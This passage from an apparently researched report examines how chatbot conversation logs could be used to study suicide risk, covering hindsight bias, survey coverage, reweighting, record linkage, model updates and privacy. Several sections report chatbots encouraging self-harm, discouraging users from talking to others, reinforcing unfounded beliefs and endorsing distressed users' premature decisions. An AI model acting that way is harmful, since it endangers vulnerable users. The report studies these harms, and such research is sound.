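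A log becomes public only if someone finds it, as Rottenberg's friend did, and the family is willing to share it. In a lawsuit, the lawyers decide which parts to quote. The Washington Post, in a December 2025 article quoted on an ethics blog by Currier, noted that the full conversations in the lawsuits were not public and that its reporters had relied on an analysis of Adam Raine's account supplied by the family's attorneys. The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in an October press release that linked to the complaints. Plaintiffs' lawyers argue for their clients, so their selections will favor messages that make the company look responsible for the harm. OpenAI has the opposite incentive when it chooses what to cite.

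Even a reader with the whole log would know how it ended, and that knowledge can affect how they interpret it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war and told some of them how it had turned out. Those people rated the outcome they had been given as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They also judged different facts in the account to be important. Similarly, someone reading a transcript after a suicide may see a remark about being tired as a warning.

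The lawsuit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, includes both kinds of evidence. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. That count seems ominous after his death, though many teenagers who ask a chatbot about ancient philosophy would get the same words. The suit also alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in the weeks before he died, which would alarm even a reader who didn't know he had died.

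### Adding a comparison group

Researchers who do psychological autopsies partly addressed this problem by studying comparison groups in the same way. A 2003 review by Jonathan Cavanagh and colleagues found that, in studies with a comparison group, about 90% of the people who had died by suicide had a mental disorder, compared with 27% of the comparison group. Without the 27% figure, nobody could tell whether 90% was unusual. But the interviewers generally knew who had died by suicide, which may have made them more likely to see a disorder in those people.

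A similar comparison using chatbot logs would be a case-control study, in which researchers start with people who had the outcome (the cases) and compare their past with that of people who didn't (the controls). They would find the cases through death records, so a death could be included even if the family hadn't gone to a lawyer or a reporter. For each case, they would choose living users of the same age, sex and country who used the chatbot about as much. They would then read the logs of the case and the controls for the same months before the death.

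Whoever reads the logs shouldn't know which ones belong to people who died. The last messages might reveal this, so the researchers could remove the final week from every log, though they would lose what may be the most informative days. They would also have to decide in advance what to count.

The choice of controls determines what the study can find. People who died by suicide probably wrote about suicide more often than ordinary users did, so confirming this would add little. It would be more useful to compare them with users who also expressed suicidal thoughts but survived. That comparison could show what distinguishes people who act on such thoughts, which is a central question in the ideation-to-action framework and can't be answered from single cases.

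As an invented example, suppose weekly flags rose steeply in the logs of 60 of 100 people who died and 20 of 100 ordinary users. The odds of a steep rise would be 60 to 40 in the first group and 20 to 80 in the second, giving an odds ratio of 6. Because the researchers chose to study equal numbers of cases and controls, they would need an outside death rate to work out anyone's risk. If 1 in 10,000 users dies by suicide in a year and the controls are typical of the rest, the yearly risk for a user with steeply rising flags would be about 3 in 10,000, which is low despite the large odds ratio.

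Such a study would also require reading the private conversations of people who can no longer consent, including what they wrote about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. It couldn't show on its own that a chatbot's replies had contributed to a death.

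## Surveys of who confides in chatbots, and who is missing from the logs

Studies of chatbot logs can include only people who use chatbots. Surveys give some idea of who these people are. Death statistics, which cover nearly everyone who dies by suicide, help show whom the logs leave out.

### Young Americans

Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organization, led two surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21, as well as the WildChat study of mental-health conversations. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025), McBain, Bozick and colleagues asked 1,058 people whether they had ever turned to generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and 13.1% said yes. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues asked 1,009 people a similar question in November 2025, and 19.2%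 said yes. Both samples came from panels that recruit households at random, which makes them better than most in this field. But only 50% to 58% of the people invited took part, and both surveys were limited to English speakers with internet access.

The timing and wording of the two surveys make the increase harder to interpret. According to the 2025 paper, the earlier survey ran in February and March 2025, about nine months before the later one. The 2026 paper dates it to 2024. The later question also added "stressed" to the feelings it listed, so the increase could include students who had asked ChatGPT for help before an exam.

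Nearly all the growth was in occasional use. In early 2025, 65.5% of those who had used AI this way did so at least monthly, which works out to 8.6% of all respondents. In November, 42.8% did, or 8.2% of all respondents. The number of young people whose logs would show their moods month after month may therefore not have grown.

The published percentages also imply that use roughly doubled among 12-to-17-year-olds, from about 8% to 16%, but barely changed among 18-to-21-year-olds (22.2% and 24.1%). The trend for the older group is uncertain because only 147 of them answered the earlier survey.

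In November, 63.3% of the young people who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one that they used it. The survey question didn't cover whether they had told anyone how they felt, so a teenager who talked to a parent about depression every week but never mentioned ChatGPT to anyone would be included in that figure. Young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician were more likely than others to ask a chatbot for advice, but those who did were no more likely to have told anyone about it.

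Belgian students gave similar answers. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026), 35 of the 42 students who had used a chatbot for support and had also been in treatment had not told their therapist about the chatbot. Clinical records will therefore rarely show researchers which patients have chatbot logs worth requesting.

### Why estimates for adults differ so much

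Published estimates of the share of adults who use AI for their mental health range from about a quarter to a half. Bernaerts and colleagues cite three: 24% in a general American sample, 35% in another, and nearly 49% among people with an ongoing psychological condition. People with a condition have more reason to look for support, which probably explains most of why their figure is higher. The 35% is harder to explain. It counts only people who use AI for their mental health at least once in a typical week, so it should be lower than a figure for any use.

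That estimate comes from *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026), which surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 through CloudResearch in October 2025. People who take paid online surveys probably try new software sooner than most. The survey also counted personal difficulties as mental health concerns. Ueda warns against treating the result as a national estimate.

Other similar-sounding figures are shares of AI users, not of all adults. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help, rising to almost half of those in severe distress. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of American adults use chatbots. If nearly a third of those use them for support, that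 is about 15% of all adults, less than half of Ueda's figure.

Shares of conversations are lower still. Bernaerts and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. The share is low partly because even people who confide in a chatbot mostly ask it about other things, which also lowers OpenAI's figures for messages and users.

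### People with suicidal thoughts

In Ueda's sample, 18% of respondents had thought about killing themselves at least sometimes in the past year. They were no more likely than others to use AI for their mental health, after adjustment for symptoms, age and other traits. But they had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, such as daily users. Only 99 people were heavy users, so the size of this difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, a study that counts conversations will give suicidal people more weight than one that counts users.

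People with no friend to confide in were slightly less likely to use AI this way, though the difference could be due to chance. This is some evidence that chatbots don't mainly reach people who have no one else.

Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety how likely they would be to seek help from various sources if they had suicidal thoughts. Participants rated chatbots below both informal sources, such as friends and family, and formal ones, such as therapists and doctors. Ueda also found that respondents preferred people to AI when they imagined having suicidal thoughts.

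Intentions to use a chatbot were correlated with intentions to use anonymous online sources, but not with intentions to turn to friends, family or professionals. Heo and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be mostly disconnected from other support. But with 58 people, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation. People's intentions are also a poor guide to what they will do late at night, when the friend they would have chosen is asleep.

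Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, asked about actual use instead. They based their questions on recurring themes in Reddit posts about AI and mental distress, then surveyed 202 American adults recruited through Prolific. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year, and all had experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, or symptoms or treatment of a diagnosed condition. About half (51.5%) had experienced suicidal ideation that year, and 37.1% had actively thought about killing themselves.

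Most of these people (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden or worry another person (62.4%). Far fewer said they couldn't afford professional support (30.7%) or couldn't get it soon enough (29.2%), and 21.3% feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, for example, had no one to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease if they were hospitalized.

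The wish not to be a burden recalls Joiner's theory, but the survey doesn't test the theory. Someone can decide not to worry their sister without believing she would be better off if they were dead. The 62.4% also includes the half of the sample without suicidal ideation.

Participants with and without suicidal ideation reported similar benefits, but those with ideation reported more harm. Two-thirds of those with active thoughts, and 44.1% of those without, reported at least one of three harms: a chatbot had encouraged or normalized a harmful behavior, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. The people most at risk may have received worse replies, or they may have raised subjects that chatbots handle badly.

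Everyone in the study had used AI for support, so the study can't show how many suicidal people do so or why others don't.

### Reports that a chatbot prevented a suicide attempt

Some people credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. The best-known figure comes from a survey that Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2024. Of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 (3%) reported that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) points out that no one had asked them about suicide. This makes it less likely that they were giving an answer they thought the researchers wanted, and other students may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

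The reports are good evidence that some users believe Replika saved them, but much weaker evidence that 30 attempts would otherwise have taken place. Most people who think seriously about suicide don't attempt it in a given year, and an acute crisis can pass within hours. Without a comparison group of similar students who didn't use Replika, nobody can tell how many of the 30 would have attempted suicide without it. The paper's abstract also describes the 3% as people whose suicidal ideation Replika had halted, which is different from preventing an attempt.

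The survey couldn't include anyone who had died, and it would have missed students who gave up on Replika after it made them feel worse. The survey's 3% figure also can't be applied to chatbots in general. Three percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be 27 million people, which is more than the about 15 million suicide attempts worldwide each year implied by WHO's rough ratio of 20 attempts per death.

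In other surveys, the results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Bernaerts and colleagues let 276 Belgian chatbot users name extra topics they used chatbots for, and one mentioned suicide prevention. Varadarajan and colleagues asked directly about staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges. Of the 107 participants who rated this as very or extremely important, 61% said AI helped with it often or almost every time. Asking everyone means the results don't depend on who brings up the subject, but they still reflect only the beliefs of people who survived.

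### How chatbot users differ from people who die by suicide

The people in these surveys differ from those who die by suicide, so selection bias could distort conclusions about suicide deaths drawn from chatbot logs. Selection bias is error that arises when the people in the data differ from the people the conclusion is about.

In the United States, men die by suicide about four times as often as women. But in RAND's November survey, 25.0% of female respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with about 14% of male respondents. This difference in chatbot use may be limited to young people, since Ueda found no difference between men and women aged 18 to 49.

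Age is probably a bigger problem. In CDC figures for 2023, American men aged 75 and over had the highest suicide rate of any age group, at around 40 per 100,000, about three times the rate for people aged 15 to 24. People aged 50 and over account for more than 40% of American suicides, but neither Ueda nor the RAND team surveyed anyone in that age group. In early 2025 Pew found that 58% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. Older people have presumably started using it more since then, but probably not enough to close the gap.

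Surveys can also include a group without reporting its answers separately. American Indian and Alaska Native people have the highest suicide rate of any racial group in the United States, and Asian Americans have one of the lowest. The early RAND survey combined both, along with Pacific Islanders, in a single "other" category of 121 respondents, so its results can't show whether American Indian and Alaska Native people use chatbots.

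Worldwide, the differences in access are larger. WHO estimates that 73% of suicides in 2021 happened in low- and middle-income countries. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology, estimates that more than 90% of people in high-income countries use the internet, but only about a quarter of those in low-income countries do. Even complete access to OpenAI's logs would reveal little about suicide in China, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, so most Chinese users talk to other companies' chatbots.

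Language is harder to compare because American death certificates don't record which language a person spoke. The RAND surveys and the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues included only English speakers. If people who speak little English are less likely to use a chatbot, or if a classifier works less well in their language, the logs will undercount them, and death records can't be used to estimate by how much.

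### Reweighting the logs

A group can have a high suicide rate and yet barely appear in the logs. In an invented example, a million older men have a yearly suicide rate of 40 per 100,000, and a million young women have a rate of 6 per 100,000. In this example, 10% of the men and 75% of the women use a chatbot, and users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else in their group. Of the users who die by suicide, 5% of the men and 40% of the women had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

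| | Older men | Young women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicides in a year | 400 | 60 |
| Of these, chatbot users | 40 | 45 |
| Of these, told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts | 2 | 18 |

The men account for 87% of the deaths but only 10% of the 20 deaths that followed a disclosure to the chatbot. Someone who studied the logs from those 20 deaths to learn what people write before a suicide would be studying mostly young women.

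Researchers usually correct for this by reweighting, which counts each person in the data for more or less so that the sample matches the population on known traits. Only one in ten of the older men uses the chatbot, so each man in the logs would count as ten, while each woman would count as one and a third. The two men and 18 women who disclosed suicidal thoughts would then count as 20 men and 24 women, so men would make up 45% of the weighted cases.

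That is closer to 87% but still far off, because the weights correct for who uses the chatbot but not for the men's greater reluctance to tell it about suicidal thoughts. A researcher who knew that 5% of the men and 40% of the women had disclosed could divide by those shares to get the correct numbers, 400 and 60. But a log can't show how many users kept such thoughts to themselves, so the shares would have to come from another source, such as a questionnaire.

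Even then, the estimate for 400 men would depend on what two of them wrote. If those two were unusually talkative, or had recently lost their wives and wanted company, the weighting would count each of these peculiarities 200 times. Reweighting works only if the people in the data resemble the missing people who share their known traits.

Ueda's survey illustrates this risk. Its quotas matched the American population by sex, age group, race and ethnicity, but 70% of respondents had ever seen a mental health professional, probably a higher share than in the whole population. Ueda notes that people on such panels may differ from the general population in their history of seeking help, and that this could affect how they use AI. Weighting by age and sex wouldn't correct this difference.

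Willingness to confide may also depend on suicide risk itself. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, describe "help negation", in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. In a study cited in a Speaking of Suicide article, only 45% of people who died by suicide had let others know, directly or indirectly, that they were thinking of it. The article's author suspects that the share who would tell a chatbot is higher, but no one has measured it.

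Opinions about chatbots could help researchers estimate who is likely to confide in one. In a June 2026 survey, the Pew Research Center found that Americans were more likely to say chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress, and that Asian adults were more positive than others. A company could ask a sample of its users such questions and include the answers when weighting its data. This would correct for differences that people are willing to report, but anyone who would hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot may not answer such a survey either.

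## Linking conversations to later attempts and deaths

No published study appears to have linked logs from a general-purpose chatbot to later suicide attempts or deaths. Brief, unsystematic searches of PubMed, preprint servers, the web and the news up to early December 2026 found none, but they could have missed a small or very recent study. In August, Crisis Text Line staff wrote in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that no research had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their suicide risk.

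Some studies have looked for harm among patients without seeing their conversations. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study that searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness, most often delusions but sometimes suicidal ideation. This is probably an undercount, because clinicians' notes mention chatbots only if the subject comes up. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, found three who said their suicidal ideation had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them. Much of the other evidence of serious harm comes from journalism. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 news articles covering only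 36 different cases.

### Logs matched to a depression score

The closest study so far has conversation logs and questionnaire responses but no data on attempts or deaths. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, analyzed 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Each participant completed the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without item 9, the question about suicidal thoughts.

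The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms of depression had a larger share of their conversations about mental health (5.7%, compared with 3.1% for the others) and between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2%, compared with 9.7%). But the best program for telling the two groups apart by their language had an area under the curve of only 0.591. About 34% of the people it flagged had such symptoms, compared with about 25% of all participants. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that the program's performance was too weak for screening. Suicide attempts are also far rarer than moderate depression.

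The logs also contained little text for following a crisis day by day. In the two weeks before the survey, the period the PHQ-8 covers, 638 of the 766 had used ChatGPT, and half of those had seven conversations or fewer.

### Following people who donate their logs

In a cohort study, researchers would recruit chatbot users, collect their logs, ask them about suicidal thoughts every week or so, and record who later attempted suicide. This could show whether what someone writes tends to change before or after their answers do.

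Users can supply the logs themselves by downloading their chat history and giving it to researchers, who call this data donation. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people did this through a website the researchers built. The files included the time of each message and the model that replied.

The main difficulty is getting a large enough cohort. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* gives the American suicide rate for 2022 as 14.2 deaths per 100,000 people. At that rate, a cohort of 100,000 would have about 14 deaths a year. If half the cohort confided in a chatbot and had twice the risk of the other half, researchers would expect nine or ten deaths in that half and about five in the other. But even if the two halves had the same risk, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling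 of risk, researchers would need around 70 deaths, which means following the cohort for five years.

Recruiting 100,000 donors would be difficult. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants (27%) donated their ChatGPT history. When researchers went back to those 767, they received 425 histories. (The 767 are probably the group that Sehgal and colleagues studied, since the numbers and entry rules nearly match.) At those rates, researchers would have to approach about 376,000 people to get 100,000 donors, and about 680,000 to get 100,000 who donated twice. At an assumed $20 per donor per year, paying 100,000 donors for five years would cost $10 million, excluding staff. These participants were also experienced at paid online studies, so the general public may be less willing to donate.

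Attempts would be easier to study than deaths because they are more common. At the US ratio of about 45 reported attempts for each death, a cohort of 100,000 people would have roughly 640 attempts a year.

Researchers could also start with people at high risk. *Improving Forecasts of Suicide Attempts for Patients with Little Data* (2025) used smartphone surveys from 623 patients at two Boston hospitals who had suicidal thoughts or recent suicidal behavior. If one in ten of them attempted suicide during the study (another assumption), that would be about 62 attempts, roughly the number expected in a year among 10,000 people from the general population. But such a cohort needs closer supervision. A team monitored the Boston patients' answers in real time and intervened when someone reported high intent. Any responsible study would have to do the same, so its results would describe people who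 are getting unusual help.

Dropout could hide the outcomes researchers are looking for. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and 439 of them responded again about a year later. Researchers couldn't tell from the survey alone whether any of the other 743 had died, were in hospital or had simply lost interest. Checking the cohort against death records would identify deaths, but not attempts that people survived.

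People who donate also differ from people who refuse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) collected donated chat histories from 237 of 1,131 Character.AI users and used a Heckman correction, which models the decision to donate together with the outcome. This correction can adjust for some hidden differences, but it depends on assumptions that the data can't fully test. It also can't recover conversations about suicide that someone deleted before donating the rest.

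### Matching accounts to death records

Record linkage, which matches the same person's entries in separate datasets, would spare researchers from recruiting people one at a time. In a simple version, a chatbot company would send a statistics agency a list of accounts and the weeks in which its classifier had flagged each one. The agency would match the accounts to death certificates and give researchers a table without names. The researchers would need a legal way to use the company's data, but they might not have to read any conversations.

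If the agency linked 10 million users and their suicide rate matched the American average, about 27 of them would die by suicide in a given week. If the classifier flagged 0.15% of users that week, the share in OpenAI's estimate, that would be 15,000 people. Flagged users presumably have a higher risk than average, but nobody has measured how much higher, so the factors in this table are assumptions.

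| Assumed risk, compared with average | Deaths that week among 15,000 flagged users | Share of all 27 deaths | Flagged users per death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 1.5% | 37,000 |
| 50 times | 2 | 7.5% | 7,300 |
| 200 times | 8 | 30% | 1,800 |

Even with the assumed factor of 50, about 25 of the 27 deaths would be among people the classifier hadn't flagged that week. Fifty is high compared with the odds ratio of 8.5 that McHugh and colleagues found for suicide plans, but their figure is an average over years, and the risk could be much higher in the week after someone describes a plan.

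One week of data would be too little to estimate the factor reliably, because a group with two expected deaths will have none about 13% of the time. Over a year, under the same assumptions, about 107 of 1,420 deaths would fall in flagged weeks, enough to estimate the factor to within roughly 20%. Linkage is therefore the most practical way to find out how dangerous a flagged week is. It would also show how many users died without ever triggering a flag.

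Matching errors matter when the outcome is this rare. Many people give a chatbot company little more than an email address, and some share an account. If the agency wrongly matched one living user in 100,000 to a suicide each year, there would be 100 false deaths a year among 10 million users, alongside the 1,420 real ones. Nearly all the false deaths would be among unflagged users, because nearly everyone is unflagged, so the flags would look less informative than they are.

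Hospital records would add data on suicide attempts, but with large gaps. According to *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients*, about 50% to 80% of people who died by suicide had earlier contact with public health care, and around 60% of those had contact in the previous month. Health records would therefore cover the last month of life for only about 30% to 48% of the people who died. Anyone who attempted suicide but did not tell a doctor would be counted as not having attempted it.

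Linkage would cost far less per person than a cohort, though it needs a cooperative company.

### Distress as a cause of chatbot use

Even perfectly matching chat logs to death records wouldn't show that a chatbot had contributed to any of the deaths. People often confide in a chatbot because they are distressed, and distressed people are more likely to die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. In the invented example below, the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Each year, 100 per 100,000 distressed people die by suicide, compared with 5 per 100,000 of everyone else, and distressed people are four times as likely to confide in a chatbot.

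| | Confide in a chatbot | Don't confide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distressed people | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Other people | 180,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Suicides in a year | 89 | 201 |
| Suicides per 100,000 | 34 | 12 |

People who confide in the chatbot have about three times the suicide rate of those who don't, and a researcher who compared only the two groups' overall rates could easily conclude that the chatbot was to blame.

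There is some evidence that distress leads to chatbot use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review from September 2026, cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, partly because people wanted company or an escape. According to *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, most studies can't show which came first because they measure distress and chatbot use at the same time.

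Studies that follow people over time can also leave it unclear whether chatbot use affects well-being or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues found lower well-being among people who kept up intensive use of Character.AI. But use at the start of the study predicted well-being a year later only indirectly, through use at follow-up. The researchers measured follow-up use and well-being in the same survey, so people may have used Character.AI more because they were unhappy.

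Reports of bad replies are hard to interpret for the same reason. The September review also cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% of whom said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Teenagers who already think about self-harm are more likely to bring it up with a chatbot, so they are also more likely to get a bad reply.

Researchers could compare users who are equally distressed. That would remove the whole difference in the example, but only because the example has just two groups of people. Real people with the same questionnaire score can be in very different states. Researchers would also have to measure distress before people start using the chatbot. If a chatbot made someone more depressed and the depression contributed to an attempt, adjusting for depression measured afterwards would hide the harm.

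### How the chatbot shapes the log

A log is also a poor measure of distress, because the chatbot's replies affect what the user writes. Someone who mentions being exhausted may disclose suicidal thoughts if the chatbot asks about them, but not if it offers tips on sleep.

Chatbots' replies also depend on how the user sounds. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) reports 324 simulated conversations with six commercial models, in which the user was leaning towards a premature decision. The models' average endorsement score rose from 18.6 when the user wrote neutrally to 31.5 when the user sounded distressed. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's messages alone gave some indication of the user's depression score. A classifier that uses the whole log may therefore be detecting the chatbot's reaction, and its accuracy could change when the company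 replaces the model.

Such changes can be large. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 14 scripted scenarios. In a scenario about self-harm by a minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for detecting the crisis in the early messages, while the newer GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that its latest updates had improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

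A new model whose questions lead more users to mention suicidal thoughts could make flagged users appear safer without helping anyone. Suppose two of 15,000 flagged users die each week under the old model. Under the new one, the classifier flags another 15,000 people with milder thoughts, one of whom dies each week. The weekly death rate among flagged users falls by a quarter, from 2 in 15,000 to 3 in 30,000, although the same people would have died under either model. Researchers would need to know which model wrote each reply. ChatGPT's exports record this, but a company can also change a model's instructions or safety filters without changing the model's name.

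### Before and after a model update

When a company replaces a model, millions of people get a different chatbot within days, and most of them didn't ask for the change. Researchers could compare suicidal talk, attempts or deaths before and after the switch. This would take little extra work if the records are already linked, and it largely avoids comparing distressed users with calm ones.

A before-and-after comparison can still mislead. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash. Their depression had fallen considerably by 10 weeks. But many would have improved anyway, because people tend to look for help when they feel worst, and the study had no comparison group to account for this.

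An interrupted time series is more careful because it projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the outcome jumps from that projection when the change happens. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used one to track the mood of r/MyBoyfriendisAI, a Reddit forum about AI partners, around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 19 changes and shutdowns at AI companion services and general chatbots. The study used Reddit forums about each product, and unrelated forums such as r/movies to account for wider trends. The odds that a post or comment expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5% when a disruption began, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The effect on the odds was about 1.46 times as large when the change removed or restricted something users relied on for the relationship.

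The 11.5% may be too high. Except when users lost access completely, Do and colleagues included an event only if it had drawn a documented negative reaction, so updates that people took calmly are missing. Users often describe losing a companion as a death, and a classifier trained on posts from r/SuicideWatch could mistake mourning for suicidal thoughts. The most upset users are probably also the most likely to post that day, so the average post could sound more distressed even if no one's risk had changed.

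Deaths would be a firmer outcome, but an update's effect on them would be very hard to detect. If an update halved the risk among the 15,000 flagged users in the earlier example, total suicides among the 10 million would fall from about 27 a week to 26. Chance alone moves the weekly count up or down by about five. Counting deaths only among flagged users would make the effect easier to detect, but the update may also have changed who gets flagged.

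An update also usually changes several things at once. Keeman and Keeman found that crisis detection improved across the three models while the safety of the advice got worse. If the effects of those two changes cancelled out, researchers would see no overall effect and might wrongly conclude that neither change mattered.

### Randomizing the replies

A randomized trial would account for differences in distress even if nobody had measured them. A company could randomly assign half of its flagged users to one kind of reply and half to another, then compare later suicide attempts. With enough people, the two groups would be about equally distressed at the start, so a difference in attempts would be good evidence that the replies had caused it.

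No one could ethically give suicidal people a reply that clinicians expect to be worse. But clinicians don't know the answers to some practical questions, such as whether displaying a hotline number is better than offering an immediate connection to a counselor.

Existing trials are far too small to link conversations to later suicide attempts or deaths. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, divided 185 adults between a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and a group that only completed assessments. At the rate in the American survey, a group that size would have about one suicide attempt a year. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika for at least 10 minutes a day, but asked them not to tell it anything sensitive. That instruction protected participants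 but probably excluded most conversations relevant to suicide risk.

In another experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) assigned some ChatGPT users to stop using AI, and they became less lonely than the control group. The effect was larger for people who had held their accounts longer, but it didn't depend on daily hours of use. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from Do and colleagues, since volunteering to take a break from AI is very different from having a companion disappear.

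With the assumed factor of 50, a trial with deaths as the outcome would need about 690,000 flagged users for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of suicides in the following week, and about 22 million to detect a 10% fall. OpenAI's estimate implies more than a million such users a week, so the company, unlike a university, could attempt the smaller trial if it could trace deaths in many countries.

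Attempts are a more realistic outcome to study than deaths. If 5% of flagged users attempted suicide within a year, again an assumption, about 13,500 people would be enough to detect a fall to 4%. Most of the cost would come from finding out what happened to them. If one reply annoyed people so much that they stopped answering surveys, the groups would no longer be comparable. By the time the results were ready, the company would probably have replaced the model.

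### What Crisis Text Line's staff proposed

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* sets out four research priorities for users under 18. The first is to learn how young people talk to chatbots when they are distressed, by reading real conversations and involving young people in the research. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) partly does this. It is based on interviews with 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks and could share transcripts. But it is small and isn't specifically about young people.

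The second priority is better detection, including tests designed for young people and systems that follow warning signs across a whole history. OpenAI's safety summaries are a step toward this, but the company has reported only its own evaluations. Glasner and colleagues tested live detection with Sona, but only in adults and on a purpose-built mental-health chatbot, a type of product the agenda leaves out.

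The third priority, following young users over time, is the furthest from being met. The agenda suggests recruiting adolescents from a psychiatric ward, surveying them several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and who they had turned to, and matching the answers to their chatbot transcripts. Researchers could run a public model through their own interface, which would store every message automatically but might feel unnatural. Or they could ask participants to download their logs, which is more realistic but more work for someone who is unwell. Both parts of the plan look feasible, since 308 of the Boston patients were aged 12 to 19 and hundreds of adults have donated their ChatGPT histories. The agenda would also track whether participants get treatment, in case a chatbot delays it.

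The fourth priority is to find out whether young people use the crisis services that chatbots recommend. The agenda cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none of whom reported contacting a crisis line despite referrals. It also proposes testing direct handovers from a chatbot to a human counselor. Crisis Text Line has an interest in the answer because it is the kind of service that would receive those users. It could start without any company's data by asking people who text it whether a chatbot had sent them.

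## Privacy, consent and the effect of being watched

Most studies that could link conversations to later suicide attempts would require researchers to keep what people wrote, often while in crisis. The usual protection is de-identification, which means removing or altering details to make data harder to trace to a person. It works fairly well on a table of ages and diagnoses, but much less well on conversations.

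### What remains after the names are gone

Software can replace an address with a placeholder, but it has more trouble with biographical details. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an attempt to prepare people's conversations with experimental chatbots for release. Addresses were easy to mask, but a remark about becoming an assistant professor in 2018 was not, because it narrows down who wrote it without containing anything that looks like an identifier.

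People in a crisis often mention details that could help identify them. A user might mention her brother's funeral, the hospital where she used to work and the month her husband Tom moved out. Very few people fit all of these details, even though each one fits many. Her spelling and favorite phrases also often recur across conversations, which could help someone link those conversations to each other.

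Human readers can catch some identifiers that software misses, but no team could check millions of conversations by hand. For *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behavior that uses passages from chat transcripts, eight researchers read the candidate passages and removed identifiers that the software had left in.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which users openly described themselves, for example by age or religion, and asked a language model to infer users' demographic traits from the rest. For 1,057 users, it reached F1 scores of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

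The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It classified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical subjects with men, and it got the age group wrong for everyone aged 45 or over. A suicide researcher who used a similar model to fill in missing ages would miss older people, who are already scarce in the logs.

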